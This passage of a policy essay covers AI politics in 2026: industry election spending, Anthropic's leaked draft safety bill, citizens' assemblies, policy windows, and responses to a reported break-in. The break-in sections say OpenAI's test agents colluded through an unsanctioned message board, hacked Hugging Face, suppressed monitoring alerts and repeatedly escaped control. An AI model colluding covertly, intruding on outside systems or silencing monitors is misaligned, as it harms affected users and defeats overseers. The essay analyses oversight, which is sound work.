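The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores, and Public First spent even more to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and made similar promises.

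In the general election, two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either AI network had backed in close races also lost. But Democrats did well nationally and took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so some of those Republicans would have lost anyway, which makes their defeats weaker evidence of a backlash.

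White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning and found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine, at a cost of $74.7 million. That is the most quoted total, but more than $64 million of it was crypto money in one Ohio race, so it is weak evidence about AI.

The networks' change of tactics is more revealing. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that Leading the Future was concentrating on safe seats. White describes the same practice in the crypto industry as a way to buy or reward the loyalty of candidates who will win anyway. A donor to a safe candidate probably hopes for a hearing later, when a committee takes up a technical bill that voters aren't following. On this reading, the industry lost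 in public and went back to seeking influence where voters weren't paying attention.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic has pressed for AI regulation more than most of its rivals, so the draft helps test whether a bill written in private favours the company that wrote it, even when that company says it wants tough rules.

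Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

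Critics compared Anthropic's text with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill would override state laws too. An earlier version would have done so for three years, and a safety group had called even that version too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's text, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them and license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

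Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set its own safety standards. With state laws overridden as well, only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

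Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had been publicly advocating the underlying ideas for months. Policymakers had wanted to see them as a bill, and Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices". Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei later acknowledged mistakes and said that he hadn't read the text and the team had gone beyond its task. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

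Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety. Fear of arbitrary treatment by the executive branch could also explain some of the text. A company with that fear would want a judge to review any order against it, and so might a citizen who distrusts the president. That concern could justify the court hearing, but not the self-certified evaluators.

Companies often send lawmakers draft language, and any member of Congress could have rejected this draft. The problem is with the process, because nobody outside a few offices could object to a text they had never seen. Once the draft leaked, Anthropic promised changes within days. Specialists rather than voters forced the retreat. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress oversees agencies largely by waiting for interested groups to sound a "fire alarm". The same arrangement can protect inattentive citizens if the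 groups can see what is going on, but in this case they could only because somebody leaked the draft.

### What people conclude when they have time to think

Officials can gather evidence of latent opinion. In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers choose ordinary people, partly by lot, give them evidence and expert witnesses, and ask for recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed, a random sample answers a questionnaire, spends about a weekend on briefings and small-group discussion, and then answers the same questions again. The change in answers is an estimate of how public opinion would shift if people paid attention.

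Governments and companies have tried versions of this on AI.

| Exercise | Participants | Main result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | 36 | In health care, accuracy matters more than an explanation; in hiring and criminal justice, it doesn't | The data-protection regulator's 2020 guidance made context one of its principles |
| Meta's deliberative poll on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots may seem human as long as users know they aren't | Advice to the company |
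| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot, about half overlapping with Anthropic's own | Anthropic added one principle, on disability rights, for Claude 3 |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Nine messages to European leaders | EU negotiators had already agreed the AI Act |
| Taiwan's online assembly on scam adverts, 2024 | 447 | Platforms should verify advertisers and share liability for fraud | A law that July with similar duties |

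The participants mostly asked for conditions on the use of AI rather than a ban or no restrictions. The British jurors, for example, accepted an unexplained diagnosis if it was more likely to be right, but wanted reasons from a system that turned down a job applicant. A poll asking whether AI should explain its decisions would have missed that distinction.

The clearest effect on law was in Taiwan, where the digital ministry recruited an assembly by sending 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers. Fake adverts showing celebrities had already cost many people money, and the ministry was preparing legislation, so the assembly probably strengthened a law that was coming anyway. It also dealt with a harm people could see. None of these exercises has led to binding rules on the most powerful models, where the public is least engaged and a substitute for its attention would be most useful.

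Even a perfectly random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a panel as small as the Belgian one can suggest ideas but can't show what share of the public would agree with them. Organisers also choose the question and the briefing material. An AI company that runs a panel can ask how a chatbot should behave and leave out whether to build the next chatbot.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that after a weekend of study, assembly participants no longer think like the public they came from, so citizens who didn't take part have no more reason to defer to them than to any other well-informed group. An assembly therefore can't supply the consent that the wider public hasn't given. It can improve procedure if officials publish its recommendations before drafting a rule and explain why they reject any of them, because opponents and journalists then have something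 specific to hold officials to.

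## When to act: policy windows and rules made in advance

A fair process can make early AI rules easier to accept, but officials still have to decide when to write them. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there is rarely a good time. Governments can easily steer a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Policy researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

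One of Collingridge's examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen smog, and by the time smog appeared, millions of people lived in places they could only leave by car.

The dilemma has exceptions, because some technologies can still be changed after they are in wide use. Governments were able to take lead out of petrol decades after it came into general use because refiners had substitutes. AI that runs on a company's own servers can be easier to change late than a car, since the company can alter or withdraw a model for every customer in a day. Reversing course is much harder once a model's weights have been published, or once a hospital has let go the billing staff that the AI replaced.

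### How a public lag makes the timing worse

Lawmaking is slow even when legislators are interested. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model. The proposal had no rules written for general-purpose models, and legislators added some during negotiations, partly because ChatGPT had appeared. Duties on the developers of those models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then, and it released GPT-5 five days later.

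Congress has been slower. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on an AI bill and had not yet released the text. The bill builds on one they got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025.

METR's measurements show how much AI could change during such delays. In May 2026 the best AI could complete software tasks that take people about three hours, with 80 percent success. If that figure grew four- to tenfold a year, the range Murphy and colleagues thought probable for METR's results, it would be between 50 and 310 hours two years later. A bill that was begun in May 2026 and took two years would then have been drafted when AI could do a morning's work, and would take effect when AI could do between a week's and two months' work.

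If legislators wait for voters before they start, the public lag adds to the time it takes to legislate. For example, if they wait three years and then take two to pass a law, companies decide for themselves for five years. The delay matters less for a technology that changes slowly, because the rules will still fit when they take effect.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Sometimes the law does change quickly. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the American federal government. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. The problem stream contains conditions that officials might come to see as problems. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often refine for years before officials take an interest. The politics stream contains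 election results, pressure from interest groups, and what officials take to be the national mood.

A policy window opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, usually after a new problem emerges or the government changes. Someone who has been promoting a proposal can then present it as the answer to whatever officials are worried about. Windows close quickly, but some are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law. Public attention matters only through officials' sense of the public mood, so a window can open on a subject that hardly anyone names when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

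Disasters can also open policy windows. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event "potentially focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The word "potentially" is there because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will change anything.

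*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on why some events have more influence on policy than others. Events have more influence when they are surprising or cause severe or widespread harm. The way people describe the problem narrows the range of possible solutions, and it matters whether one agency or several are responsible. A single event seldom opens a policy window alone, and change more often follows several similar events.

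The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is the standard example of a policy window that was used successfully. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years but passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. School shootings get at least as much attention but rarely change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when a subject is this contested, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's.

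### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in the summer of 2026 provided a test. On 8 July, OpenAI began evaluating its models' hacking skills, using tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

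OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, and two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at its offices. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators published their report on 26 August and wrote that, apart from the redactions they flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own report the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

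The break-in fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden, revealed the possibility of worse harm, and affected an identifiable company and its users. Lawmakers and the public learned who was responsible on the same day. But it was not very severe, since nobody died and few people outside the industry could have noticed any damage. That probably helps explain why Gallup's figure for technology was still only 1 percent in September.

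OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. DeLeo and colleagues note that when people accept a disaster as unforeseeable, they shift blame from those responsible to chance. Bonta's description implies that OpenAI was negligent, which is for a court to decide. If OpenAI is right, the whole industry was unprepared, and common standards are the obvious remedy. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single the company out.

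### What the break-in caused

Much of what happened afterwards had other causes as well, and some of it had started earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Connection to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order, with a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI | None, since it came first |
| 23 July | House bill requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful models | Close, though the sponsors probably had a draft |
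| September | Talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill | Weak |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Partial |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Direct |
| 19 November | AI safety caucus in the House | Strong, since its founders cite the break-in |
| 3 December | Deadlines for companies to hire outside auditors | Indirect, through the accord |

The kill switch bill best fits Kingdon's account. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Few offices could write such a bill in two days, so it was probably drafted before the disclosure.

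The Senate talks had a different trigger. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

By mid-September Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals, but too little political support to act on them. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police". There was also no obvious agency to act. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to the Commerce Department, the Lieu–Moran bill gives it to Homeland Security, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, but no bill had enough support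 to reach the floor.

The administration chose self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of checks on each company, some carried out by outside evaluators and an independent board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The break-in was one of those failures, and Anthropic had since disclosed that its models had entered outside systems. So the accord looks like a response to accumulated events, as the research DeLeo and colleagues review would predict, and it might well have come without the break-in.

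The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

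The break-in influenced California's suit more than any other response, and the suit didn't need a new law. Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. He is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up related profits.

It is too early to conclude that the event failed to change federal law. A statute that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would become law in December 2027. Democrats will also take control of Congress in January, although any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced, and Trump could still veto new legislation.

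### Why demand can fall once officials act

Public demand for action can fall once a government acts. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public responds to policy roughly as a thermostat responds to temperature. People demand more when they have less policy than they want, and their demand weakens as they get it. In symbols, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more.

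Defense spending is the best-known case. In 1980, more than half of respondents to the General Social Survey said the country was spending too little on defense. By 1983, after a large military build-up, only about a quarter said so. The recession may have contributed, but the drop is in the direction Wlezien's model predicts.

Suppose Dana, the invented billing clerk, wants AI rules of strictness 60 on a scale of 100 and thinks the country has 10, so she wants 50 points more. She then hears that the companies have signed an accord at the White House and will hire auditors. She assumes strictness is now 40, and her demand drops to 20 points. If the accord has really raised strictness only to 15, the rules are still 45 points short of what she wants. A well-publicised voluntary pledge could therefore reduce public demand for a law by more than it tightens the actual rules.

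This depends on people noticing. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that the public responds more to policy on prominent issues, and few Americans probably followed the accord closely enough to adjust their views. AP-NORC's poll on the speed of AI development closed the day before the signing, so repeating its questions would give a rough test. The result would also help distinguish Wlezien's model, in which demand falls because people think the government has done something, from Downs's cycle, in which interest fades even if the problem remains largely unsolved.

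### The case against using crises

Critics of crisis lawmaking object first to its haste. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the House voted on the final version the day after it was introduced. DeLeo and colleagues add that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything, because many such laws just give existing programmes more money.

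Officials in a hurry also overreach, sometimes by accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. The department placed export controls on two models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, but a statute with the same flaw could have stayed in force for years.

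Rules written after an accident may also fit only that accident. After the Titanic sank in 1912, lawmakers required ships to carry more lifeboats. The Eastland, an already unstable Great Lakes steamer, took on extra boats and rafts in July 1915 and rolled over at its dock in Chicago three weeks later, killing more than 800 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the added weight.

The kill switch bill may have a similar weakness. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a shutdown button would not have helped until somebody knew to press it. Monitoring would have mattered more, but agents can interfere with that too. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI found that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The bill would let a federal cybersecurity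 agency decide which models and incidents to cover, so the agency could correct some of this.

These objections apply more to writing a law during a crisis than to passing one that specialists have already debated. Waiting for calm also has a drawback, because Congress rarely acts on AI when nothing has gone wrong. One of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). If so, governments can't count on learning from several small accidents before a large one.

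### Ways to act before the public catches up

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee a technology's effects well enough to make the right decision the first time. The main ways of preparing for AI are all meant to follow this advice, but they depend on public attention to different degrees.

Drafting a bill and waiting is the strategy that depends most on attention coming in a burst and settling on the problem the bill addresses. Attention may settle on something else, as it did when voters took up data centers, and a draft written for 2024's models may be out of date by the time legislators want it. Interested parties are also the most likely to have a text ready, as Anthropic did. Publishing drafts early would let opponents find the faults before the rush to legislate, and revising the drafts every year would keep them usable.

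A trigger rule takes effect only when tests show that AI has reached a specified ability. For example, a law could require outside security checks once METR finds that an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people eight hours. The experts and the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree by seven years about when that will happen, but both could vote for the same rule because it would require nothing until then. A rule set to start in 2030, the experts' median date, could take effect three years too late if AI kept improving at its recent pace.

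Triggers need public attention mainly when legislators pass them. They can fail later, when the threshold is close and companies ask to raise it while few voters are watching. Measurement is another weak point. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is easy to check but is a poor measure of what the model can do. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model just over the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the computing, and the new model would fall below the threshold. Tests of ability are more relevant, but developers have reason to prefer low scores. Testing can also be dangerous, since the Hugging Face attack grew out of a capability test.

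Sunset clauses make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which creates an opportunity to change policy without a crisis. They work best when powerful groups would lose from a lapse. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of new drugs, under a law that expires every five years. Congress has renewed it each time, often adding other reforms, while most voters ignored the issue. The companies want fast reviews, so they have as much reason as the regulator to want the law renewed. The federal ban on assault weapons, by contrast, had organised opponents and expired in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Strict AI rules might also expire, with 86 percent support but nobody to press for renewal.

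A sunset clause can also be written so that industry needs the renewal. Roll Call reported in September that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Companies that want one national rulebook would have to return to Congress before the three years were up, and legislators could ask for stronger safeguards in exchange. A mandatory review is milder because it obliges officials to report on how a law is working but doesn't force anyone to act, so it depends on someone in Congress reading the report.

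Incident reporting needs the least public attention and could help create it. In late 1974, for example, a United Airlines crew misread an ambiguous instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided hitting a hill. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and their plane hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that a warning from one crew would reach the others.

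AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control during tests, but had told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Investigators learned of the rest only after one incident had become notorious. California already had a reporting law, but as passed in 2025 it required companies to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. A separate category covered models that deceive their developers. Officials would have learned of the pattern sooner under a broader reporting requirement.

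Reporting fails if companies fear that every report will bring a lawsuit, or if officials receive hundreds of reports and can't tell which are serious. NASA's system protects pilots who report their own unintentional errors from some penalties, but such protection would be harder to justify for a company that ignored warnings. Investigations also take time if, as METR wants, independent investigators can run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that a narrower first inquiry could get basic facts to the public sooner.

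All of these depend on officials who understand the technology. They must run the tests that set off triggers, notice when forty incident reports describe the same fault, and explain a draft bill to legislators the week after an accident. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that his bill with Blumenthal would add more formal procedures. How much of this work the public can see is a separate question. In September a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework behind the June executive order, which was still confidential three months later (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

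Expertise lasts only if legislators keep funding it when nobody is asking them to, and they often don't. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after two decades of reports on subjects like this one, and the White House pandemic office lost nearly all its staff within three years of the law that created it. Fees from AI developers, like those drug companies pay for drug reviews, would make a testing agency less dependent on annual budgets. But the agency would then depend on the companies it tests, which might threaten to stop supporting the fees if its reviews became too strict.
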